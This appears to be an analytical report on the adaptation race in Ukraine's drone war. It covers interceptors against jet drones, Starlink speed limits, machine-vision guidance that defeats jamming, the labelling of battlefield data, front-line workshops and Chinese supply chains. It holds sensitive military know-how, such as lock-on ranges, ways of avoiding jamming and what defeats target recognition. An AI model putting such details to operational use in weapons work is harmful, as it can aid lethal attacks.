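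Ukraine gave F-16s it already had a new task instead of developing a new drone, and allies supplied the missiles. But this brought back the cost problem that interceptor drones were meant to solve. At the late-November pace, 40 per cent of the kills is about 350 a week. Even if pilots made half of them with the aircraft's cannon, they would fire more than 170 missiles a week at drones. Drapatyi says that Ukraine is short of missiles for its F-16s and its Soviet-designed MiG fighters. Using the cannon saves missiles, but it takes great skill and brings the pilot close to a target packed with explosives. NV also cites ISW's warning that the flights wear out aircraft that are already hard to maintain and keep them from other missions.

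Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, describes jet drones as a threat to the cheap layer of air defence that keeps the whole system affordable. The heavy use of F-16s supports this.

Other weapons filled some of the gap. Katola's *From laser to F-16 cannon* (2026) reports that within 13 days Ukraine showed jet drones being brought down in six ways. A laser and a ground robot were new, though a presidential adviser thought it too early to talk about serial production of the laser. Ukraine also put gun turrets around Kyiv. ISW doubts that turrets alone could protect the whole country, because they can't move and would take a long time to install.

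The contribution of radar and software is harder to estimate. Judging by the table of crew reach, it could be large, because an earlier warning or a faster decision helps every gun, aircraft and interceptor. But nobody has published warning times for the summer and the autumn, or said which radars or programs changed. The effect of training is also hard to estimate. Crews and fighter pilots gained months of practice against jets, and Ukraine offered units five times the usual reward points for shooting one down.

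Muchitsch credits engineers, manufacturers and soldiers but doesn't say how much each contributed. To separate the causes, someone would need a monthly record of which weapon shot down each jet drone and how much warning the weapon's crew had. On the available evidence, F-16s and better use of existing equipment probably accounted for much of the early success, and new interceptors added to it as production grew.

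### Remote pilots and the Starlink speed limit

An interceptor with an onboard satellite terminal can take commands from a pilot in another part of the country. Soldiers at the launch site still have to prepare and launch it, but they don't need to know how to fly it. A pilot in a quiet region can help defend one under attack. This partly solves the problem of crew positions, since Ukraine can open more launch sites without training a pilot for each.

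Piloting an interceptor from a distance is harder in the final seconds because the video reaches the pilot late. At a closing speed of 700 kilometres an hour, a delay of a tenth of a second corresponds to 19 metres, several times the wingspan of the drone. Remote piloting therefore works better when the interceptor can approach from behind or when onboard software takes over at the end.

Remote piloting also made the interceptors subject to the speed limit on Ukraine's military Starlink terminals, which Ukrainian officials reported on 14 October. The limit of 160 kilometres an hour was slower than even a propeller-driven Shahed, so an interceptor that stayed connected couldn't have caught one from behind. On 23 October US President Donald Trump said that Musk had lifted the limit, but Zelensky and Ukrainian soldiers said it was still in place. The next day, Zelensky confirmed that speeds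 were back to normal.

ISW's interception rate dropped by three points, or 30 more jets getting through out of every 1,000, which is surprisingly small for such a severe restriction. Interceptors with an ordinary radio link would have kept working, and the F-16s and guns did keep working. The comparison may also understate the effect of the restrictions, because by Cook's count they lasted longer than those ten days, and some may have been in force during ISW's baseline period.

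Two days after Zelensky's confirmation, Ukraine stopped 56 of 70 jet drones in one night, or 80 per cent. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reports similar rates in some units. It also reports that the Starlink disruptions exposed Ukraine's reliance on American technology.

### Russia's next moves

Russia seems to want more jet drones as well as better ones. Zelensky said in September that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target.

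Jet drones may also be getting harder to hear. *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that ISW has raised the possibility that they make their final approach silently and evade some acoustic sensors. A rumour spread in soldiers' chat groups that Russia had added an electric motor for this purpose, but Zelensky's defence technology adviser denied it. A jet drone could also shut down its engine and glide. Unless it dived, it would then lose speed, giving crews with radar a little more time.

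## Machine vision as an escape from jamming

Video delay doesn't hinder an interceptor that can steer itself through the last few hundred metres. It uses machine-vision guidance, software on the drone that recognises or follows a target or the terrain through a camera. Radio jamming doesn't affect a camera, so a drone that guides itself might seem to escape the adaptation cycle.

Machine vision takes a drone out of only part of the radio contest. Molloy describes fibre-optic cable and self-guidance on the final approach as two responses to the same jamming. A guidance module is usually smaller than a bar of soap, so the drone avoids the weight of a long cable. But the software depends on what the camera can see, and the opponent can change that or wait for bad weather.

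### Holding a target after the link fails

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers. It describes the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system for FPV drones. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. Once the pilot finds and locks onto a target, the software flies the drone the rest of the way.

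A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. It draws a red square around the target, and one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, keeps adjusting the outline as the target moves.

The drone has to lock onto its target before a jammer cuts its link, so the lock-on distance matters. Early systems could lock on from about 300 metres, barely beyond the reach of a trench jammer. The average in combat has since risen to about a kilometre. From that distance, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes a minute to reach the target, and cutting the link during that minute no longer protects the target. A jammer with a longer reach can still cut off the video before the pilot has found anything to lock onto.

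### Finding a position and steering an interceptor

Long-range drones use cameras in place of satellite navigation. An onboard computer compares the ground below with stored satellite images, and the best match gives the drone's position. Between matches the drone relies on its inertial sensors, whose error has little time to build up if the computer finds a match every minute or so.

Visual navigation works only if the ground has features the drone can match. Skydio, the American drone maker, uses a related method that tracks how the scene moves past the drone's cameras. At first it worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras saw too few distinct features from higher up. Skydio raised the limit to 300 metres with better software and a large amount of its own flight data.

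Map matching doesn't remove the need for people either. CSIS reports that the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, may account for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, and a person mostly steers the final approach.

Interceptor drones have the least time for human steering, especially when they meet a jet drone head-on. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that new interceptors already destroy Shaheds autonomously and that one developer can automate 95 per cent of an interception. The ministry doesn't explain what the 95 per cent measures. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes an interceptor called Octopus, designed to attack without a person approving each interception.

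### How much the hit rate rises

Based on interviews, CSIS puts the share of drones that hit their target at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. CSIS adds that crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this is hardly separate evidence, because a crew needs about eight drones per hit at a hit rate of 12 per cent and about 1.3 at 75 per cent.

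Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller rise in hit rate, from 30–50 per cent to around 80. The figures probably come from an unnamed Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in the summer of 2024. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, the official said the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent. The improved rate was a prediction at the time.

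None of these figures comes from a trial in which crews flew both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming. Skill also makes a large difference. CSIS's interviewees said the best pilots hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help. The software would roughly double their rate, while a beginner might gain far more. A figure for guided drones could also be too high if it left out those that never locked on to a target. A hit doesn't always destroy the target either, because the software can steer a drone into a tank without finding its weakest spot.

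Ukraine evidently believes the software helps. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of that year's production. By June 2026 the defence ministry wanted computer vision on every drone at the front.

### What the opponent can attack instead

Software that follows a target the pilot has chosen doesn't have to recognise it as a tank, so a steel cage or a new coat of paint does little against it. But the target has to stay visible and stand out from its background. If smoke hides a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour for five seconds, the truck will be about 40 metres from its last tracked position. Smoke protects a parked truck much less, because the drone can hold its course.

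Software that chooses targets itself can recognise only things that resemble the images it was trained on. Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine's Drone War* reports that Russian forces routinely add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, and that this makes Ukrainian models less reliable unless their training images are updated.

Both armies also set up decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS credits AI with spotting decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys among the main problems for target recognition. Both claims can be true, because a model that has learned to recognise one decoy may fail against the next version of it.

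Russia's Tyuvik is a light attack drone that, according to ISW, homes in on a target after its operator has chosen it. Developers presented it in June 2024 and announced serial production 11 months later. Another Russian drone, the V2U, which Ukrainian military intelligence described in 2025, appears to pick its own targets.

| Use of machine vision | What the software needs | What can defeat it |
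|---|---|---|
| Following a chosen target | A target that stays in view and contrasts with its background | Smoke, trees, fog |
| Recognising a target | A target that resembles the training images | Cages, camouflage, decoys |
| Matching the ground to a map | Distinct features that still look like the stored images | Cloud, fresh snow, open water |
| Steering an interceptor | A clear view of a small, fast aircraft | Cloud, frost, an unfamiliar airframe |

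The camera can also fail without enemy interference. Arab News' *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine’s drone defense* (2026) describes an interceptor whose camera froze in flight in sub-zero temperatures, which ruined the mission. Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* shows that the cold was a wider problem that winter.

### The fog at Pokrovsk

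Fog costs the attacker nothing except waiting for it. It weakens the contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings. If *V* is the visibility, which meteorologists define as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, then the share left at a distance *D* is

0.05^(*D*/*V*).

When visibility is 200 metres, an object keeps 22 per cent of its contrast at 100 metres and about 1 per cent at 300. A drone that could lock onto a truck from a kilometre away in clear weather might have to come within 100 or 200 metres. A reconnaissance drone several hundred metres up would see almost nothing. Guidance software has the same limits because it works from the same picture as the pilot.

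In early November 2025, fog covered Pokrovsk for several days, and Russian soldiers drove into the city's southern outskirts on motorbikes and in civilian cars. The Ukrainian corps defending the area said the fog limited its aerial reconnaissance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates with drones—until fog arrives in Pokrovsk*. Briefly's *Heavy fog is punishing Ukraine's drones in the key city of Pokrovsk* reports that the estimated number of Russian troops in the city rose from about 200 to more than 300. ISW judged that the weather contributed to the Russian advance but wasn't decisive.

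Russian gains fell from about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December to about 10 at the end of the year. David Axe's article for CEPA credits Ukraine's new thermal cameras for the drop. However, those figures cover the whole front, and the gains peaked three weeks after the vehicles drove into Pokrovsk.

Thermal cameras see farther than daylight cameras in thin fog, but dense fog scatters and absorbs much of the infrared radiation too, a limit that both Briefly and CSIS mention. The new cameras also did not keep Ukraine from losing ground in the city. By 10 December the Ukrainian command had acknowledged partial withdrawals, according to Kasapoğlu.

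Ukrainian forces had more success in later fighting near neighbouring Myrnohrad, where 11 Russian tanks burned. Euromaidan Press credits ground robots, AI and signals intelligence (intercepting and locating enemy radio transmissions). Fog has almost no effect on radio waves, so a force can still locate enemy transmitters and send its drones to search the area.

Changing the camera can also create work for programmers. In a thermal image, a tank's hot engine may stand out while its painted markings disappear. A model trained only on daylight images therefore needs training on thermal ones too.

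### Keeping the software current

Ukraine's largest known programme for this work began with volunteers who became the defence ministry's Avengers team. In 2022 they collected video from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in it. The models lost much of their value after the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, because few Russian vehicles still passed such cameras. The retreat was not intended to defeat the models, but the team still had to start again with drone video, in which vehicles appeared at different angles and sizes.

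Collecting video is now easier than labelling it. Kirichenko reports that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit organisation, has gathered 2 million hours from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022. Before software can learn to recognise a howitzer from raw video, someone has to mark where the howitzer is in the picture and what type it is.

The ministry lacked the staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped. The Avengers team wrote common rules for the labels and recorded details such as season and image resolution. It also trained models to suggest labels, which human analysts could correct.

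By 2026 the collection held 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. If each frame took a minute, labelling them all would take one person about 40 years of full-time work, yet at 25 frames a second they amount to only about 56 hours of continuous video. Nobody needs to label every frame, since neighbouring ones are nearly identical, but with 2 million hours of video, people still have to choose what is worth labelling.

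The next step is to retrain the models. The developers prefer several small models, each for one kind of footage, because these are more accurate on drone video than one large model. Small models are also quick to retrain and run on the cheap chips that fit in an expendable drone.

Testing requires a separate set of images, because a model can do well on the images used to train it and still fail on new ones. The Avengers team's test set for a Russian tank includes different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets, but it covers only disguises that the testers know about. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) recommends that the US military also test AI against battlefield conditions that were absent from its training. The head of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics told Kirichenko that poorly trained build-your-own drone kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly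 failed.

The ministry says the Avengers models detect 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, in more than 100,000 video streams a month, which means they miss three in ten. This may be acceptable when the models help analysts watch video, but a drone that searches alone has no analyst to notice what it missed.

Finally, somebody has to install the new version on the machines. The best-documented example is Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound rather than by images. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then retrains the model and updates all the stations remotely.

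Drones are harder to update, because many sit in boxes without a connection until a crew unpacks them. Fitting a guidance module to a new drone model takes longer still. ZIR System, a Ukrainian maker of such modules, needs several weeks to a month. CSIS says that engineers retrain the visual recognition models frequently, but doesn't give an interval. The closest general estimate, cited in Axe's article for CEPA, comes from Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA. He found that new drones and new defences against them appear every two weeks to three months.

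### Sharing the battlefield data

Ukraine lets others train models on the state's data because a private company could hardly build a collection of this size itself. A government resolution allowed this in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were also using Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform with daylight and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather. Outside official programmes, the foreign company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of video from the war, Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*.

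According to DroneXL (2026), Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to the Avengers platform, under an agreement signed on 24 August. In return, the UK government offered Ukraine the help of British universities, researchers and technology companies. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the British defence ministry invited proposals from up to a dozen companies a month later.

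The companies never receive the images. They send their training code to the platform and train their models there, a Ukrainian defence official told UNITED24 Media. Ukraine also removes identifying details and makes the data available only after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay makes the data less useful for keeping up with the enemy. If Russia changes its camouflage faster than Ukraine makes new images available, a British company will be training its model on camouflage that Russia no longer uses.

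### Less radio work, more data work

Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that AI guidance largely solved jamming. The guidance spread among FPV drones in 2025 and, in 2026, among winged drones that attack supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Axe has a point about the final approach, where a small jammer on a truck now offers much less protection.

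The rest of the flight still often depends on radio. The Hornet, one of the winged drones, is made by Perennial Autonomy, the current name of a company founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). The Azov unit added Starlink to this drone. When Axe's article appeared in July 2026, Ukrainian crews were still hunting Starlink jammers, which they would have had less reason to do if the drones no longer needed a pilot.

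A drone that found and chose its own targets could do without its radio link, but it would depend more on recent, well-labelled images. Data work therefore replaces radio work mainly where software chooses the target. If a pilot still chooses it, the force needs fewer new images but has to protect the link for most of the flight.

The exchange can still favour the attacker. Russian soldiers have to weld a cage onto every vehicle, while engineers can copy a retrained model to thousands of drones at almost no cost. But retraining requires images from combat, so the first drones to encounter a new disguise may miss.

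Kasapoğlu finds that people still fly or supervise most drones, and that the software mainly helps with navigation, recognition and the final attack. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

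## Who does the redesign work

Texty's *From repair to innovation*, apparently written in 2024, describes a repair in a Ukrainian unit's workshop. A pilot with the call sign Smoke came back from a three-day mission and went straight there with video of a drone that kept crashing. Dmytro, one of the engineers, suspected the part that handles the picture and checked how it behaved on other drones from the same manufacturer. He found the fault and fixed it within an hour. Sending the drones back to the factory would have taken two days each way, and the next mission was two days away.

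### From the pilot to the factory

Smoke noticed the failure, and his report went only a short distance to Dmytro, who diagnosed and fixed it. Texty doesn't say whether Dmytro changed the faulty part or only restored it, so the job may have been a repair rather than a redesign.

Another request to the same workshop clearly led to redesign. Pilots had realised that the Russians were finding their launch sites by the strong radio signal the drones sent at take-off. They asked for a way to take off with the signal at low power and turn it up later. The engineers searched online for a method, rewrote the code and loaded it onto all the unit's drones. The pilots diagnosed the problem, the engineers designed the solution, and production consisted of copying software. The pilots needed little retraining because they had proposed the change.

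Responding to a new jammer usually involves more people. The crew reports losing the picture, and electronic warfare specialists like Istek's team in the Khartiia brigade work out which frequencies the enemy is using. If the drone's radio can move to a free frequency, the unit's workshop can make the change. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, the change often takes hours instead of days or weeks. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes the engineers of one such unit as go-betweens who turn what the crews need into design changes, often with help from private suppliers.

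If the radio can't reach a free frequency, company engineers have to find or design another radio, and factory workers have to fit it. ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026) describes how manufacturers learn of faults. A marine with the call sign Manuti, who looks after drone software in the 38th Marine Brigade, says that his workshop is in constant contact with manufacturers and that they correct some faults in later batches. The engineers in Texty's account send large bomber drones straight back to the maker if they crash for no obvious reason or won't take off.

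Texty's workshop test-flies drones from unfamiliar makers in a field before any crew relies on them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) visited a battalion with separate rooms for engineering, programming and testing, where soldiers tried new features on a simulator.

A modified drone can reach the front quickly. A manufacturer told Molloy that a parcel from Kyiv reaches the front-line city of Sloviansk in under ten hours. Trainers then teach the crews. Ukraine had dozens of private drone schools before it set up a national network of certified centres in 2025. Instructors keep rewriting the courses to match what crews report from the front. A basic course takes about 30 days, though Molloy adds that real competence takes combat experience.

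Few of the people in the workshops trained for this work. Manuti used to repair helicopters, and his brigade picked the rest of the team from soldiers who could solder and understood electronics. One of them works on assembly and another on relays and ground equipment. Maksym, a former bartender from Kharkiv interviewed by 112.ua, is now chief technician of a National Guard drone unit. Zaichyky's *About the drone workshop that helps to destroy the russians* describes soldiers who learned mainly from online videos. An intelligent beginner can evidently learn to swap a transmitter. Diagnosing a fault that nobody has seen before is harder, and Dmytro says new problems come up every day.

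### Molloy's 38 interviews

Between 2024 and 2026, Molloy interviewed 38 Ukrainian and Australian citizens, including people at both ends of this chain. The Ukrainians were soldiers with front-line experience and people who develop or build drones and defences against them. The Australians were officials and specialists. In interviews of up to an hour, she asked prepared questions and left room for others. She had 20 of the interviews translated from Ukrainian, then sorted all the answers by recurring theme.

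One interviewee says that every brigade or unit has a technical team that takes drones apart and rebuilds them, and that almost no drone flies in its original form. Manuti independently says the same of his own workshop. Interviews suit questions like this one, about how people organise their work.

The interviews are much weaker as evidence of how often something happens or how well it works. No Russians took part, and the manufacturers have an interest in describing their industry as fast. All participants are anonymous, so a reader can't tell who saw an event and who heard about it. Many of the longest quotations come from one Ukrainian manufacturer. The story of soldiers in the Kursk region shooting slow fibre-optic drones with shotguns appears in nearly the same words under two participants' numbers, and both versions refer to video footage, so it may be a single second-hand account.

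### Minutes per drone

Workshops report how long individual jobs take. Glavnoe's *Workshop in Kharkiv* adds a figure from border guards who build their own FPV drones.

| Job | Reported time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Checking video, controls and motors on a familiar model (Texty) | Up to 5 minutes | Routine preparation |
| Changing frequencies and settings, sometimes moving an antenna (Texty) | 15–30 minutes | Partly redesign: fitting a known fix |
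| Changing the control or video channel (Zaichyky) | 30–60 minutes | Redesign: fitting a known fix |
| Test-flying 15 to 20 drones from an unfamiliar maker (Texty) | Half a day | Testing |
| Developing a new part with a 3D printer (Texty) | A couple of days | Redesign |
| Assembling an FPV drone (Glavnoe) | 2 hours | Production of an existing design |

If each of the roughly 200,000 drones that Ukraine used per month in 2025 needed 20 minutes to an hour of work on arrival, the total would be roughly 67,000 to 200,000 hours a month. Texty's engineers work 12 to 14 hours a day. At 12 hours a day for 25 days a month, about 220 to 670 people could do all of it.

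The true number must be higher, because the drones arrive at units spread along the whole front rather than at one big workshop, and each unit wants its own technicians close by. According to 112.ua, every unit of the National Guard has a drone repair laboratory. A Ukrainian officer told TechRadar that every military unit should have a laboratory that can also modify drones. The estimate also leaves out diagnosis and design, which take longest when a problem is new.

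The company engineers are harder to count. *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that Ukraine gained 41 new aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. Drone makers account for almost all of this growth. Molloy reports more than 500 companies producing FPV drones in 2025 and about 800 in the whole defence sector, which includes suppliers, repair firms and transport companies.

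OSW and Molloy count companies, not engineers. If 500 companies each had five to twenty people redesigning drones, the total would be 2,500 to 10,000. That would still exclude the unpaid volunteers who build drones at home, such as those in OPB's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025).

Flying the drones also takes many people. A manufacturer told Molloy that to attack one trench, a team needs a pilot, a driver, a commander, an antenna technician and a warhead specialist, plus separate groups for reconnaissance and signal relays. A battalion's drone platoon has about 30 people. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch Ukraine created for drones in June 2024, have about 20,000, including workshop staff and researchers, and most brigades also have drone units. Redesign probably occupies thousands of people in Ukraine, far fewer than flying and supporting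 the drones, though some people do both.

### Late deliveries and direct orders

The workshops do much of their work because drones arrive out of date. One of Molloy's interviewees says delivery often comes six months after purchase. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* reports that a frequency stayed usable for about six months in 2023 but now lasts three months or less. A drone built for the frequencies in use when it was ordered may therefore be useless when it arrives.

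The Ukrainian state buys drones in batches of 10,000 to 20,000, and thousands ended up in warehouses, undamaged but easy to jam. At first, crews swapped them through military chat groups, sending drones to sectors where the old frequency still worked. Some units traded hundreds for a few modern video transmitters. ReDrone, a workshop run by a Ukrainian charity called the Sternenko Community Foundation, grew out of this barter. It replaces outdated transmitters and takes parts from drones it can't make usable.

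ReDrone refits between 1,000 and 2,000 drones a month, which is a lot for a charity but at most 1 per cent of what Ukrainian forces use. At its highest rate, the workshop would need ten months to refit a batch of 20,000, and the new frequencies would be out of date long before it finished. Refitting can save some drones, but only faster buying or parts that are easy to swap would remove the problem.

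In June 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry tried to speed up buying by opening DOT-Chain Defence, an online system through which brigades in important sectors order FPV drones directly from approved suppliers. OSW counted only about a dozen approved manufacturers that autumn. Brave1, the state body for defence technology, runs a wider online market where units can compare equipment and contact the manufacturers.

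Units get some of this equipment with points they earn for verified strikes. They submit video of the strikes for officials to check, then exchange the points for new drones on the Brave1 market. So a manufacturer whose drones hit their targets gets more orders without waiting for anyone to write a requirement. The government can also steer the effort by changing the rewards, as it did for jet drones.

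But an order shows a manufacturer only which drone a unit prefers, not why the others failed, which is what an engineer needs to know. TechRadar reports that many companies with large contracts never hear from the troops who use their products. Buyers without combat experience often choose the cheapest offer, which gives the manufacturer little reason to ask. Points are also weak feedback because they reward confirmed hits, so a workshop that restores a jammed video link earns none until its pilots hit something.

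Brave1 also funds new ideas directly. In its first two years it made 750 grants totaling about $86 million, or roughly $115,000 each on average. A grant that size could pay a small team to build and test a prototype, but could hardly pay for setting up mass production.

### Too many models

Hundreds of companies working separately have produced many kinds of drones, and the Unmanned Systems Forces alone use more than 250 models. According to ILDU's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions*, engineers in the International Defence Legion, which recruits foreigners, have to sort each delivery by size, control frequency and video frequency before they can start preparing the drones.

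The variety of drone models makes a fix harder to spread. Each model has its own settings for how strongly the flight computer corrects the drone's movements, and Manuti warns that a drone flies badly with software meant for another model. A change that works on one model therefore has to be tested again on the next. Manuti would choose a few of the best models and build those in large numbers.

In December 2024, Ukraine moved towards uniformity by requiring suppliers to have their drones certified. According to OSW, the paperwork delayed urgently needed deliveries and created openings for corruption. Variety also has advantages. A jammer that stops one model may not stop another, and Russia can't destroy an industry of scattered workshops by hitting a few factories with missiles. *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* credits this dispersal with helping production survive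 years of strikes.

### What Russia copies and what it builds in quantity

Russia concentrates more of the work in large organisations, such as the Alabuga zone, which builds Geran drones, and Rubikon, a drone organisation that tests new tactics at the front. If a factory builds few designs, engineers can fit a better antenna to every drone on the line without having to adapt it to 250 models.

Fibre-optic drones show what such a system can do. According to OSW, the Ukrainian military had early models in 2023 but set them aside to work on AI guidance. Russia used its own in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region. OSW dates the first deliveries to the Ukrainian military to April 2025, about 13 months after the first Ukrainian copy of the Russian design. Some units probably got them earlier through volunteers.

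Ukraine lost this time partly because its developers backed a different technology, and a centralised system can also back the wrong one. Large numbers of drones also don't help without people to fly them. In October 2025 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv told the Institute for the Study of War that the Russian forces facing it still relied mostly on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators for fibre-optic ones.

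Russia's fastest reactions seem to be in electronic warfare. One of Molloy's interviewees says that after Ukraine moves a group of drones to a new frequency, the Russians can find and jam it within a couple of days. Russia took much longer to copy Ukraine's drone branch, setting up its own in November 2025, 17 months after Ukraine.

Russian soldiers also modify drones near the front, so the two sides differ in degree. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Russian state news agency TASS, describes a military workshop that turns about 1,500 captured Ukrainian drones into 300 to 400 Russian ones every two weeks. One team takes the drones apart, another changes the software so they work on Russian frequencies, and a third assembles them and trains the pilots. TASS has reason to make the workshop sound impressive, but the division of labour closely resembles that in Manuti's workshop.

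Molloy concludes that Ukraine adapts faster and more effectively than Russia despite having a much smaller economy, but Russia was quicker to equip its army with fibre-optic drones. Her interviews can't settle the question because they include only one side.

### Chinese magnets, motors and fibre

Neither Russia nor Ukraine makes all the parts its engineers need. Chinese companies build the modems used to steer some Gerans and probably designed the Geran's newest antenna, so part of Russia's redesign work takes place in China. Ukraine also depends on Chinese suppliers, though estimates of how much vary widely.

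Horowitz and colleagues write that nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war and that the share had fallen to around 38 per cent by 2025. Molloy describes an almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors, microelectronics and processors. OSW estimates that 90 per cent of the optical fibre on the market is Chinese. In 2024, 98 per cent of the small drones Ukraine imported, nearly 600,000 aircraft, came from China.

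The figures measure different things. A manufacturer can buy a motor from a Ukrainian company and count it as Ukrainian even if the magnets inside are Chinese. The drone maker Vyriy announced in 2025 that it was building drones entirely from parts sourced in Ukraine, according to OPB. Buying parts in Ukraine makes a manufacturer less vulnerable if a foreign supplier stops selling motors or cameras, but the Ukrainian suppliers may still need Chinese materials. Horowitz and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 38 per cent figure, so we can't tell from it how many drones Ukraine could build if Chinese exports stopped.

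A Ukrainian engineer told Molloy that he and his students turned their classroom into a drone laboratory when the full-scale invasion began. They knew how to assemble the drones but couldn't get components until friends who had gone abroad began posting them from Germany, the Baltic states and Australia.

In May 2025 Zelensky said China had stopped delivering drones to Ukraine, but OSW found no drop in deliveries in the customs records. Most of the goods arrive through other countries, and Polish drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. OSW therefore expects that a Chinese ban aimed only at Ukraine would have little effect, and it considers a worldwide ban unlikely.

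Replacing Chinese parts is also redesign work, and it can be very slow. One drone maker told Molloy that his company had been trying for four years to switch to Western chips. He couldn't find any motor magnets in Australia that didn't come from China. A workshop can switch a drone to a new frequency in half an hour, but only if someone sells a transmitter for that frequency.

### Ukrainian specialists and interceptors for the Gulf

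The war with Iran that began in late February 2026 created demand abroad for Ukrainian help. Iran attacked Gulf states with Shaheds, drones that Ukraine had spent years learning to shoot down. In early March, according to Molloy, 11 countries including the United States asked Ukraine for help. They were interested in interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs as little as $1,000, and in the people who knew how to use them.

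Molloy calls both the expertise and the equipment indispensable to the defence of the Gulf. She doesn't say how many specialists or interceptors Ukraine sent, or how many Iranian drones they stopped, so we can't tell from her account whether the interceptors would have worked without the Ukrainians. Finding out would require comparing local crews that had Ukrainian support with local crews that had the same interceptors but no support, against similar attacks.

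An untrained crew might well have struggled. An interviewee from a brigade that uses 14 kinds of interceptor says that pilots need to train with radar as well as learn to fly, and that interception succeeds when the pilots and the radar crew work together. He adds that manufacturers are trying to build fully autonomous interceptors but haven't yet succeeded. Remote control, which Ukraine first used to shoot down a Shahed in March 2026, might let a pilot in Kyiv help a crew in another country, though that crew would still need a radar to find the target.

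Experience in Britain also suggests that training matters as well as equipment. Soldiers there had learned at a drone school to race small drones through obstacles, but not to approach a target slowly and unseen. An instructor told Molloy that the soldiers called their two days with Ukrainian operators the most valuable training they had ever had, though this is their opinion rather than a measured result.

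The specialists' help in the Gulf may have involved little redesign. Ukrainian engineers had already done that work at home, so a country that received their interceptors could start with distribution and training. It would need redesign once Iran changed its drones. In April 2026 Zelensky announced a "Drone Deal" that offers partner countries Ukrainian drones along with expertise, software and help connecting them to their own defences. Ukraine has a commercial interest in selling the whole package, but a country that bought only the drones would have to find its own engineers when the drones stopped working.

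## What the cases share and where they differ

How soon such a buyer would need engineers depends on which part of the drone the enemy attacks and how hard that part is to change. Both varied widely across the five contests.

### Where each contest lost time

| Contest | What failed | What answered it | How long it took | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio links | Control links under jamming | New frequencies by setting or software, new radios where the old ones couldn't reach them | Hours to days in a unit's workshop, often six months for a delivery of new drones | Buying and delivery |
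| Fibre-optic cable | Jammers, which can't affect a cable | Nets, shotguns and Ukrainian copies of the drone | A week for the first copy, about 13 months for official deliveries, 19 months for 2,200 km of nets | Making fibre in quantity, putting up nets by hand |
| Satellite navigation | Receivers under jamming | Antennas with more elements, better guidance for some American bombs | 17 months from 12 elements to 32 on Russian drones, three months for JDAM, no fix for Excalibur before deliveries ended | Probably design, because only the American makers could alter the Western receivers |
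| Interceptor drones | Interceptors too slow for jet drones | F-16s, better use of existing equipment, faster interceptors | About five months to get from 50–60% to at least 80% | Mass production and pilot training |
| Machine vision | Software trained on old images, cameras in fog | Retraining on new images, thermal cameras | Several weeks to fit a guidance module to a new drone, no published interval for retraining | Collecting and labelling images |

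In three of the five contests, the longest wait came after someone had a working design. Copying the fibre-optic drone instantly would have shortened the Ukrainian military's wait for it by less than 2 per cent. Finding the cause of a failure was also usually quick once soldiers had wreckage to examine, though recognising that drones were being controlled through mobile phone networks took about four months.

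Who controlled the part also mattered. SpaceX could block Russia's Starlink terminals within ten days, while Ukrainian engineers could change neither the speed limit on their own terminals nor Excalibur's receiver.

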